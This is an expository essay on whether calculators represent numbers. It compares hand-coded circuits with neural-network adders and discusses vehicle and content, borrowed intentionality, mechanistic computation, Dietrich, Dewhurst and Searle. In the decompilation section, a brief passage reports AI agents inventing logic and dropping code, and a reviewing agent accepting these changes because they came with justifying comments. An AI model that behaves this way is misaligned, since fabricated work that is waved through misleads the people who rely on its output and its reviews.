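# What calculators represent, and whether it matters if they are conventional programs or neural networks

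## The calculator question and the terms it needs

A calculator takes in signs for numbers and gives back a sign for their sum, product or quotient. People say that it represents numbers, but philosophers have long argued about which states of a device stand for something and what makes them do so. Engineers have usually built calculators from hand-written programs and logic gates. They can also train a neural network to calculate. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which an automatic procedure usually sets. This raises the question of whether the way someone builds a calculator affects what it represents.

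Two devices each add two whole numbers from 0 to 15. One is a chip that runs hand-written code, and the other is a trained neural network. Each number fits in four binary digits, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to check them all. If both devices get all 256 right, do their internal states represent the same things?

Such pairs exist. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained networks to add on a grid of cells, where one small network repeatedly updates every cell from the cells around it. They ran 13 of their four-bit adders on all 256 pairs. Eleven made no mistakes, and the other two missed one pair each. Whether the networks match a chip depends on when the answer is read. The answers were right throughout the 64 to 128 updates covered in training, but when they let four of the networks run longer, three had lost between 31% and 98% of their correct answers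 by update 256. A chip's signals also take a moment to settle, but the chip then holds the answer.

For larger numbers, nobody can check every pair. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to find the smallest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained one with 57 adjustable numbers that got all 10,010 test sums right, but there are about 10²⁰ possible sums. A proof can cover the sums that weren't tested. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network trained on 400 pairs of numbers and gives a proof that it adds any two whole numbers correctly.

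AdderBoard also accepts networks whose weights a designer worked out directly, without training. In April 2026 the smallest of these had ten weights, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent designed one with five in eight minutes. Being a neural network is therefore separate from being trained, though the usual contrast with conventional programs treats the two as the same.

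### How each device adds

In a conventional program, a person writes instructions over named data, for example `total = a + b`. A compiler translates this line into machine instructions that fetch the bits stored at two addresses, add them and store the result. A circuit of logic gates does the adding. Logic gates are small components that output a high or low voltage (1 or 0) depending on the voltages they receive. Two gates are enough to add a single column of binary digits. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, which gives the digit to write down. An AND gate outputs 1 when both bits are 1, which gives the carry. Engineers call this pair of gates a half-adder. A chain of half-adders, with extra wiring to pass each carry to the next column, is called a ripple-carry adder. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*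 (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) works through 2 + 3, which in binary is 10 + 11. The right-hand column, 0 + 1, gives 1 and no carry. The next column, 1 + 1, gives 0 and carries 1. The carry becomes the leftmost digit, so the result is 101, which is binary for five.

In a small neural network, each unit in the middle, or hidden, layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinearity. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output units then take weighted sums of the hidden values. Back de Luca and colleagues write the whole network as F(**x**) = W² ReLU(W¹**x**), where **x** is the list of inputs and W¹ and W² are tables of weights. Without the ReLU, the two tables could be combined into one, and each output would be a single weighted sum of the inputs, which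 cannot reproduce an XOR gate. Training starts with random weights. It runs the network on example sums, measures the squared difference between its outputs and the right answers, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves the weight slightly that way. Zhechev and Walas's four-bit adders needed about 3,800 such steps on average in the faster of two layouts.

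A network's accuracy can improve suddenly. In a typical run described by Zarechnev, the network gets half or more of the individual digits right for thousands of training steps while almost none of its complete answers are correct. The share of correct complete answers then rises from near 0% to above 90% within a few thousand steps. Back de Luca and colleagues proved that a large enough ensemble of two-layer networks, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, learns binary addition exactly with high probability. Their training examples are single steps of the addition procedure rather than whole sums, and 40 of them are enough for ten-bit numbers.

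Most neural networks run on ordinary chips, so a neural calculator usually contains gates that add. Those gates add products of weights and activations (the momentary values of the units), not the two numbers the user typed.

### Number and numeral, vehicle and content

Five is a number. "5", "V", "101" in binary and five strokes on a wall are numerals, signs that people use for it. The same marks can stand for different numbers, since "101" is five in binary and one hundred and one in decimal. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, hold that machines and people following a procedure handle only strings of symbols, and that these are linked to numbers by a notation, which they define as a function from strings to numbers. They name the philosopher Michael Rescorla as someone who denies that computation applies primarily to symbols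 and only secondarily to numbers. Both sides can agree that a calculator's display shows numerals.

The content of a state or symbol is what it is about, and the vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries that content. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) notes that the word "vehicle" is useful for talking about a state before deciding what content it has, or whether it has any. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan explains the distinction with an adding device and two mappings. One mapping groups the device's physical states into numerals, and the other assigns numbers to those numerals. When the device is in the states that map to 2 and 3, it moves to the state that maps to 5.

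On the chip, the voltages high, low, high map to the numeral 101, and 101 maps to five. In Zhechev and Walas's networks, the vehicle for one output bit is a disc of cells with a radius of four. The bit counts as 1 if the average value over the disc is positive and as 0 if it is negative. The people who train such a network choose both mappings for its inputs and outputs, but neither for the cells in between, because the training error is measured only on the output discs. A chip designer, by contrast, can usually say which wire is the carry line.

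### Function and algorithm

The computed function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the outputs are produced. For the two four-bit adders, it is a table with 256 rows. An algorithm is a series of steps and intermediate results that produces the pairing. Implementation is the relation between an algorithm or function and the system that carries it out. One device could add by working out carries from right to left, while another could store all 256 answers and look them up, and they would compute the same function by different algorithms.

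Even tiny networks can differ in this way. The two half-adders below are small enough to check by hand. Each takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs the digit to write down and the carry.

The counting network has two hidden units, *p* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) and *q* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where the −1 comes from an extra input that is always on. Its outputs are digit = *p* − 2*q* and carry = *q*.

The difference network has three hidden units: *u* = ReLU(*a* − *b*), *v* = ReLU(*b* − *a*) and *w* = ReLU(*a* + *b*). Its outputs are digit = *u* + *v* and carry = (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2.

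| *a*, *b* | Counting network: *p*, *q* | Difference network: *u*, *v*, *w* | Digit, carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The two networks give the same outputs in every row, so nobody could tell from the outputs that their hidden units differ. In the counting network, one hidden unit, *q*, always equals the carry, while no single hidden unit does in the difference network. The difference network also has different hidden values for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, whereas the counting network has the same values for both.

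The formulas in a trained network do not come with labels, so someone has to recover them. This is the work of interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The field exists because people specify how a network learns, not what it learns. Its researchers have studied several networks that perform addition.

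### Borrowed and original content

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of the number 7, where a person's idea of 7 is about the number, but the number itself is not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry also attributes intentionality to words, pictures and the symbols of formal languages, insofar as someone uses them to convey what is on their mind.

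That condition leads to a distinction between borrowed and original content. Borrowed content, which philosophers usually call "derived intentionality", is content that a thing has only because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. Original content doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the thing. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate borrowed content with an encyclopedia, whose pages are about thousands of things only because readers use them that way. If someone moves the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might believe the machine thinks, but on the usual view its content is still borrowed. A calculator seems similar, because the "5" on its display is about five only because people write numbers that way. The standard candidate for original content is a thought, such as a shopper's thought that the bill comes to five, since nobody else has to interpret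 it for it to be about five.

Dennett and Haugeland call this picture a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". They think the most promising approach is to deny that even the contents of minds are original in the required sense. The distinction is still useful for sorting positions, including the position that no content is original.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether a neural calculator really represents numbers, as a conventional one does, may be asking any of these:

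- What is the whole device about? If someone keys in 2 + 3 and the display shows 5, is the device as a whole about those numbers and their sum, and is that equally so for the chip and the network?
- What are its internal states about? The chip has a carry line and the difference network has *u*, *v* and *w*. Martínez divides questions of this sort in two: whether a state is a representation at all, and, if it is, what its content is.
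- Is that content original or borrowed?

The answers to these three questions can vary independently, so an argument that settles one may leave the other two open. Someone might think that both devices as wholes are about sums, because people read both displays in the same notation, but that only the chip has a part that is about the carry. Someone else might think that both devices have the same contents throughout, but that the chip borrows its content from its programmers while the trained network does not, because nobody chose what its hidden units would do. A third person might think that all the content in both devices is borrowed, so that how a device is built affects what its internal states are about but not whose content it is. Which combination is right depends on what fixes content, and philosophers disagree about that.

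### What different fields mean by "representation"

Some apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "represent". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation, in the ordinary machine learning sense, as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Engineers can build, compare and improve such encodings without an account of what determines their content. Philosophers mostly want that account, and they usually hold that a state does not represent something merely by correlating with it. Papailiopoulos uses the word even more loosely on AdderBoard, where he writes that hand-set weights prove that an architecture "can represent addition". He means that some choice of weights makes it add, which is a claim about the functions it can compute and not about what any of its states stand for.

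*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these uses into three levels. The half-adders above show how much the levels differ.

In the loosest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. By that standard, the two input bits represent the digit of the answer, since they determine it. Baker and colleagues report that this usage is fairly common in machine learning. It implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and that a state cannot represent something wrongly.

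The next level requires information that is relevant to the task or in a format that the rest of the system could use, and often requires both. A common test of format is whether a weighted sum can recover the information. A weighted sum of *u*, *v* and *w* gives the digit, but no weighted sum of *a* and *b* does. In this sense, the digit becomes available only in the hidden layer, although the information was present from the start.

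The strictest standard requires that the system use the state. Suppose we add a spare hidden unit to the difference network that copies the value of *q* and has an outgoing weight of zero. We could then read the carry from that unit alone, but the output would never depend on it, so the unit would meet the looser standards and fail this one. We can test whether the system uses a unit by changing the unit's value and watching the output. Baker and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers increasingly run this kind of test, while most tools for comparing representations across systems still test only for the looser standards.

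They do not rank the levels, which they think serve different research projects. They also accept that a system could have representations at all three levels without having a mind or understanding anything. They think the "original" representations that some philosophers believe set minds apart would have to be something more.

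## What the names, bits and gates of a conventional program stand for

Of the two adders, only the network seems to need decoding, because its hidden units have no labels. The conventional program has a variable called `total`, the chip stores numbers in a documented format, and the chip's designer can point to the carry wire. But people can change the names, the number format and even which voltage counts as 1 without changing what the chip does. If such labels still decide what the program's states are about, then how someone builds a calculator matters a great deal, because the program would have definite contents from the start and the network would have none until somebody found them.

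### Names

Suppose a programmer renames `total` to `x7` throughout a program. The compiler then produces the same instructions as before, since it uses a variable's name only to keep track of which storage location each line means. Renaming `total` to `difference` would not change the sums either. (Some programs look variables up by name while they run. In those the name is itself a piece of data, and a careless renaming can break them.)

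Names do affect the people who read them. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that AI researchers give to parts of their programs after what they hope those parts do. McDermott's main example, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and so assumes what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of AI tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which a system can score well by picking up statistical shortcuts.

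If routines are given meaningless names like G0034, as McDermott suggested, an adding routine is easier to identify than an "understanding" routine. Someone can enter the numerals for 2 and 3 and see the routine return the numeral for 5. But they have to know the notation, and a better name for the routine would not teach them that.

In 2026 hobbyists did something like this on a large scale with commercial video games. They decompiled the games, which means they reconstructed source code from the finished programs. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI methods for decompilation, nobody can recover the original text with certainty, because compilers strip out meaningful variable names and custom data structures, and many different source texts compile to the same program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a website for volunteer decompilers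 closed in October because AI models had made it easy to do work that used to take teams years.

In most of these projects, the new source code, built with the original compiler and settings, has to produce a program identical to the original byte for byte, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains. This test is stricter than checking that the rebuilt game plays like the old one, but it doesn't cover names. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) notes that a function that passes may still have a name like `func_80012345` and variables with names like `arg0`. Choosing readable names is a separate and longer job.

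Leftover symbols and debugging information sometimes preserve the original names, and the site's administrator told users that the newest models are much better at cross-referencing these sources. Where neither survives, people and models have to guess. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) scores such guesses by the share of original names they reproduce exactly. If the programmer wrote `count`, `buffer` and `total` and the model proposes `count`, `buf` and `total`, it gets two out of three, although `buf` would tell most programmers the same thing as `buffer`.

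The names in a program more plausibly record what a programmer had in mind than give the program's states their content. They are evidence about that content, and can be wrong. A game rebuilt with function names like `func_80012345` still keeps score. If names supplied the content, every program would lose it when compiled, which usually happens before the program first runs.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how Maurice Heumann and others set AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game, which launched, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was "extremely readable" but also "semantically wrong", because the agents had used the wrong types, invented some logic and left other logic out. A reviewing agent had accepted many of these changes because the agents that made them had written comments justifying them.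 Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic check of each function against the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions now match byte for byte.

Experiments suggest that language models also rely on names when they read code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing the code's structure. The models they tested generally did worse when the names became uninformative or misleading, and their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. A reader who assumes that `total` holds a total relies on the name in the same way, and is usually right because most programmers choose accurate names.

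### Bits

Without the names, a program still has its bits, but the same bits can stand for different numbers in different formats. In an unsigned byte, the columns are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right, so 11111011 stands for 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 251. Most computers also use two's complement, which represents negative numbers by counting the leftmost column as −128. In that format, the same byte stands for −128 + 123 = −5.

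Adding 7, which is 00000111 in both formats, gives the nine-digit result 100000010. An eight-bit adder drops the leftmost digit and keeps 00000010.

| | First byte | Second byte | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 11111011 | 00000111 | 00000010 |
| Unsigned | 251 | 7 | 2 |
| Two's complement | −5 | 7 | 2 |

One circuit works for both formats because the two readings of a byte are either equal or 256 apart. Dropping the ninth digit removes 256 from the sum, so any difference of 256 between the readings disappears. Chip designers therefore do not build a second adder for negative numbers.

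Whether the circuit got the answer right depends on the reading. Its output of 2 is correct for −5 + 7, but on the unsigned reading the sum is 251 + 7 = 258, so the circuit has overflowed and given a wrong answer. For 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000, the unsigned reading gives 127 + 1 = 128, which is correct, while two's complement gives 127 + 1 = −128, which is wrong. The voltages are the same whichever format the programmer has in mind, so they don't determine whether the circuit has made a mistake.

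Other operations do depend on the format. If a program tests whether 11111011 is greater than 00000111, the answer should be yes for 251 and no for −5, and processors have different instructions for the two cases. Copying the byte into sixteen bits also requires a choice, since 251 needs eight zeros in front and −5 needs eight ones. So an engineer can often work out which format the programmer used by studying what the rest of the program does with the byte, which constrains its interpretation in a way the byte alone does not.

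It still leaves a lot open, since 251 could be a price in cents or the letter û in a common text encoding. Even if the byte has to be a whole number, the adder alone permits many more readings than two. For example, each byte could stand for the remainder when three times its unsigned value is divided by 256. The three bytes in the table would then stand for 241, 21 and 6, and the addition would still be correct, because 241 + 21 = 262, which leaves a remainder of 6. The carries also work, because each column is still worth twice the one to its right, apart from multiples of 256. Any odd multiplier works, so 128 ways of pairing the 256 bytes with the numbers from 0 to 255 make the circuit an adder that wraps around at 256. People would use only the pairing with multiplier 1, for reasons that lie outside the circuit.

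### Gates

The name "AND gate" depends on the convention that a high voltage is 1 and a low one is 0. With the opposite convention, the same gate is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
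| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| *Name of the gate* | | AND | OR |

In a half-adder, swapping the labels also turns the XOR gate into XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same. The next table gives the digit, then the carry, then the number they make when read together in binary.

| Input voltages | Output voltages | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0, 0 → 0, 0 (zero) | 1, 1 → 1, 1 (three) |
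| low, high | high, low | 0, 1 → 1, 0 (one) | 1, 0 → 0, 1 (two) |
| high, low | high, low | 1, 0 → 1, 0 (one) | 0, 1 → 0, 1 (two) |
| high, high | low, high | 1, 1 → 0, 1 (two) | 0, 0 → 1, 0 (one) |
| *Names of the gates* | | XOR, AND | XNOR, OR |

In every row of the last column, the output is one more than the sum of the inputs, so the relabelled half-adder computes *a* + *b* + 1.

The same thing happens to a whole four-bit chip with five output wires. When it adds 2 and 3 under the usual labels, the inputs are 0010 and 0011 and the output is 00101. With the labels swapped, the inputs are 1101 and 1100 (13 and 12) and the output is 11010 (26). The swap turns each input *n* into 15 − *n* and the output *m* into 31 − *m*, and 31 − (*a* + *b*) always equals (15 − *a*) + (15 − *b*) + 1. Nobody could tell by watching the chip, however closely, whether it is adding two numbers or adding two numbers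 and then adding 1.

If we swap the 0 and 1 labels on the inputs and outputs of one of Zhechev and Walas's neural adders, it too computes *a* + *b* + 1. So the chip's meaning is no easier to determine from its inputs and outputs than the network's is.

### Program, process and subject matter

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that his field had been confused since its beginnings about what is a sign and what is signified, and about what is concrete and what is abstract (*Computational Reflections*, MIT Press, May 2026).

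A restaurant's billing software might contain the line `total = a + b`, which adds a tip to the price of a meal. The program is a text that someone can print out or edit. The running process is a series of voltage changes, which takes time and uses power. The text specifies the process, and states of the process stand for amounts on the customer's bill. These two relations can fail separately. If a programmer writes code that adds the tip twice, the process may follow the text perfectly, but the total will still be wrong.

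Programmers use words about meaning both for what code makes a machine do and for what the code is about. When Heumann called the rebuilt code "semantically wrong", he meant that it would make a computer behave differently from the original game. Shen and colleagues call their renaming "semantics-preserving" because the program does the same thing afterwards. Smith's example is "interpretation". A logician who interprets a symbol says what it refers to, but an "interpreted" language such as Python is one whose programs another program carries out. Such words can make it seem that knowing what a line of code makes the machine do is enough to know what the line is about.

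Smith held that computing always involves both meaning and mechanism. Numbers are abstract, so no mechanism can act on them. Turing's machines work on numerals instead, and on the classical view computers are "numeral crunchers". Yet people identify what computers do almost entirely by what the numerals mean. Smith argues that one could not even say that a computer adds or counts without assuming some relation between numerals and numbers.

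Smith applies this to the distinction between a program and its data. If one half of a computer's memory is said to hold the program and the other half the data, changing either half while the other stays fixed will usually change what the machine does. People describe a change to the data half as running the same program on new data, and a change to the program half as running a new program on the same data, but Smith says that nothing in the bit patterns warrants the distinction. The byte 11111011 is again an example, because on the x86 processors in many personal computers it is also an instruction that lets the processor respond to interruptions. Processors do treat a byte differently when they fetch it as an instruction, but that is a difference in how the machine handles the byte, not in the byte's pattern.

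This blurs the usual contrast between programs and networks. The chip that runs a neural adder handles the weights as data, but for the person who trained the network, the weights play the role of a program, because they make it add rather than do something else.

### Computing without representing

If names, bits and gates don't determine what a calculator's states represent, one response is the mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini set out in 2007. On this account, a machine can compute without its states representing anything. Dewhurst summarises and defends the account in *Rejecting the Received View*.

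According to the account, computing consists of processors manipulating strings of digits. A "digit" here is a physical state, not a numeral, and two states are digits of the same type if every processor of a given type treats them the same way. In the chip, a high voltage is one type of digit, a low voltage is the other, and the gates are processors. An engineer can write down how each gate responds to each pair of voltages, and how the gates connect, without mentioning numbers. Piccinini and Dewhurst hold that this description is enough to say what the chip computes. The chip may also represent numbers, but being a computer doesn't guarantee that it does, and if it does, a theory of representation has to explain why.

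One advantage of the account is that it explains how an engineer can find a faulty gate with a voltmeter and the chip's specification, whatever the customer uses the chip for. Another is that it doesn't require us to choose among the 128 readings of a byte.

The opposing position is that nothing counts as a computation unless it has representational content. Dewhurst takes it from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who calls it "the received view". Sprevak's notion of content requires only that a state be about something, not that it involve a mind. The strongest of his three arguments is a version of the gate example. A component outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. AND and OR are different functions, so if computing means computing a particular function, the component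 performs no definite computation until its voltages have content.

Dewhurst accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that, without content, there is no fact about whether the component computes AND or OR, but he denies that anyone has to settle that to say what it computes. In his view, a table of voltages identifies the computation completely, and "AND" and "OR" are labels that people add at a higher level of description. He says a voltage is an instance of a digit, not a representation of one. The drawback is that a calculator, considered only as a computing mechanism, does not add, though people may describe what it does as adding, or as adding with an extra 1.

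Sprevak next considers two adding machines, one that runs on electrical signals and another that runs on marbles. They have no physical inputs or outputs in common, so he argues that they compute the same function because the signals and the marbles represent the same things. Dewhurst argues instead that the machines perform the same computation only if their digits and processors have the same structure, and that what people take the marbles to mean is irrelevant. He admits that this may be counterintuitive, since two devices whose inputs and outputs mean the same things could be performing different computations. On his account, the chip and the neural adder could give the same 256 answers without performing the same computation, even if people read both displays in the same way.

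These two replies are hard to reconcile. Dewhurst answers the gate argument by identifying the digits by their voltages, and the marble argument by setting voltages aside and comparing structure. But an AND gate and an OR gate, taken alone, have the same structure. Each outputs one type of digit only when it receives that type at both inputs, which is the high voltage for the AND gate and the low voltage for the OR gate. Suppose a marble device releases a marble only when marbles arrive on both of its tracks. Whether it matches the AND gate or the OR gate depends on whether a marble corresponds to the high or the low voltage, which the structure does not determine. A mechanist can reply that computing systems are whole circuits, in which gates have different roles because of how they connect. This is true of most useful circuits, and it lets the mechanist tell the digit gate from the carry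 gate in a half-adder, but swapping every label at once still gives a second reading of the whole circuit.

Sprevak also imagines two internally identical machines, one that plays chess and one that predicts the stock market. People tend to say both that the machines do the same thing and that they do different things, and he thinks only content can explain both reactions. Dewhurst replies that the machines perform one computation with two uses. That seems right as far as it goes, and a calculator is an everyday example, since the same keystrokes might total a restaurant bill or distances on a map.

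The remaining argument, which is the weakest, is that the standard examples of computation all seem to work on representations. Sprevak's examples include an electronic computer and the clerk Alan Turing imagined following rules on paper, and he grants that the argument is "far from conclusive". Dewhurst objects that computers might all represent things without that being what makes them computers.

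Dewhurst then argues that the received view would make computing depend on observers. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, shape and weight. Either coin switches on the same internal state. Which coin that state represents depends on facts outside the machine, such as the country it is in and the coins it usually receives. Dewhurst concludes that the state represents something only relative to an external observer, and that an objective theory of computation should leave representation out.

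The inference is hasty, because some facts outside a machine are not about an observer. People in Panama City would mostly put the same coins into a vending machine even if nobody had ever wondered what its internal state represented. The example does show that what is inside a machine may not be enough to determine what its states represent. To reach his stronger conclusion, Dewhurst would have to show that no outside facts except those about an observer could determine it, and he describes his paper as only the beginning of such an argument.

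### Whether anyone could understand a calculator without content

In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989), the philosopher Eric Dietrich replies to Stephen Stich, who wanted psychology to do without content altogether. Dietrich argues that even the study of calculators needs content in its explanations.

Dietrich's example is a four-function calculator of unknown design. Pressing 2 + 2 gives no answer, but 2 2 + gives 4, so the operation apparently has to come last. Pressing 1 2 3 4 + gives 7, as though the calculator had kept only the last two numbers. Pressing 1 2 + 3 + 4 + gives 10, so it can also carry a result forward. Dietrich's investigator guesses that the calculator stores numbers in a stack. Each new number goes on top, and pressing + replaces the top two with their sum. Written with the top number on the left, the stack in the last sequence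 goes from (2 1) to (3), (3 3), (6), (4 6) and finally (10).

Dietrich generalises from this. To explain how a system computes a function *F*, an investigator breaks *F* into simpler functions *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ that people already understand, so that applying them in order gives *F*. The investigator then shows that the system passes through a series of physical states, and pairs each state with an input or output of one of the simpler functions. This pairing is an interpretation. The philosopher Robert Cummins had also made interpretation central to explaining what computers do. In the calculator, the simpler functions are putting numbers on the stack, taking them off and adding them. Dietrich claims that nobody can treat a change of state as the addition of 1 and 2 without being prepared to treat some of the states as representing 1 and 2.

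He adds that errors show up only under an interpretation. If a telephone receiver turned the signal for "hello" into the sound of "goodbye", it could still follow strict electrical and acoustic regularities. The fault exists only for someone who knows what the signals are supposed to convey, just as 251 + 7 overflows only when the bits are read as unsigned numbers.

A mechanist can answer part of this. Dietrich does not mention that the stack hypothesis predicts what happens after 1 2 + 3 4 +. The stack should hold 7 and, below it, the earlier 3, so pressing + again should give 10. A calculator that kept only the last two entries would have lost the 3. This is a good test of the internal design, and someone could run it by tracking which patterns are stored and in what order, without any view about what they stand for. It is hard to avoid saying what they stand for when describing the addition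 itself. A full table of patterns would describe it in principle, but for ten-digit numbers the table would be impossibly long, while "it adds the top two numbers" is short and covers every case. That is a strong reason to use the description, but not obviously a reason to think that the patterns were about numbers before anyone described them.

Dietrich acknowledges how much the description depends on the person giving it. His investigator could have decided that the interesting fact about the calculator was its silence after 2 + 2, and people who had never learned addition would come up with a different theory of the device. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks goals shape explanations in every science. He and Dewhurst agree that the physical facts do not single out addition, and that people who say the calculator adds are interpreting it. Dewhurst concludes from this that the theory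 of computation should leave content out, while Dietrich concludes that the theory can't work without content.

Dietrich also offers an argument meant to hold whether or not anyone understands the machine. Philosophers often call computers "formal symbol manipulators", meaning that they respond only to the shapes of symbols and never to their meanings. Dietrich's counterexample is a computer evaluating `(+ x 1)` in the programming language Lisp. The computer cannot add 1 to the letter x, so it looks up what `x` currently stands for, say `6`, and uses that. The machine therefore treats `x` as denoting something, and what it does next depends on what `x` denotes. Dietrich concludes that the symbol has a meaning for the machine and not just for its users.

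Piccinini considers a very similar case, an instruction to repeat some action until a variable P has the value TRUE. He accepts the term "internal semantics" here, but in Dewhurst's account of his view, the word TRUE only points to the physical state that P must be in for the repetition to stop. An engineer could describe that state by its voltages. Smith's warning about using semantic words for mechanical facts also applies, since "`x` denotes `6`" may just mean that the machine fetches `6` from the location it has recorded for `x`.

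Dietrich could reply that fetching, if systematic enough, is all there is to denoting. Even so, the argument would not show that the machine's symbols denote numbers. He says himself that `x` means the expression `6` to the machine, while its users take `x` to mean the number six. The look-up connects one symbol to another, and every further look-up inside the machine would do the same.

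## The view that makers and users give a calculator its meaning

If every look-up inside a calculator leads only to another symbol, something else has to connect the symbols to numbers, and people are the obvious candidates. Engineers choose a code for the numerals on the keys, and shoppers read the display as an amount of money. On one long-standing view, a calculator's states are about numbers only because people built it and read it that way, so all of its content is borrowed from them.

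The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of this view. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) considers a computer that prints "4" when someone types in a question about 2 plus 2. He says it has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything: "All the computer has is more symbols." He thinks any content it seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. People say that an adding machine knows how to add and that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle thinks they talk this way because tools extend human purposes, and that it doesn't show that the machines know anything.

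### Searle's argument from syntax

In a thought experiment, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and an English rule book that tells him how to match them by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since he has done everything a computer does when it runs one.

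*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) sets out this view as premises and a conclusion. "Syntax" here means rules for handling symbols by their shape, and "semantics" means content.

1. Computer programs consist only of syntax.
2. Human minds have semantics.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics and does not guarantee it.
4. Therefore, running a program does not amount to having a mind and does not guarantee one.

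This conclusion is about minds, and someone can think that a calculator represents numbers without thinking that it has a mind. The first and third premises do imply that running an adding program doesn't, by itself, make any state be about a number, but something other than the program might. To show that a calculator's content is borrowed, Searle also needs to assume that nothing else about the machine, such as its circuitry or its history, supplies content without people's help. He treats this as obvious, writing that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Most rival views reject this assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, answers that a running program is a causal structure in a physical device and not bare syntax.

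The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland also disputed the third premise, accusing Searle of assuming what he had to prove. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Searle replies that the premise is a logical truth, and supports it with a variation on his Chinese room. He could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, while somebody at the window read them as stock-market predictions. He sees no limit to the readings that people could give.

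Only 128 of the astronomically many ways of pairing bytes with numbers make the eight-bit adder an adder, which is a limit of a kind on what its states can represent. So the chess example supports the claim that a program doesn't determine a single content for its states, but it gives less support to the claim that the program contributes nothing to what they represent.

A common reply to the Chinese room is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the baskets and the rule book. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. The arithmetical version is a little less clear-cut, because someone who spent a week applying the shape rules of a binary adder might well notice the pattern and guess that the slips of paper were sums. They couldn't tell whether the rules added two numbers or added them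 and then added 1, but nobody could learn even the Chinese word for "hamburger" by applying shape rules. Searle could still respond that the person who guesses already understood numbers before entering the room.

Searle thinks the argument covers neural networks too. He replaces the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit. In the counting half-adder, the person playing *q* would receive two numbers, add them, subtract 1, and pass on the result if it was positive. Unlike the man in the room, this person does arithmetic, but they don't know that the result is a carry. Searle adds that a computer working one step at a time can do any computation that a network does in parallel. He therefore thinks that replacing the chip with a network cannot give a calculator content of its own.

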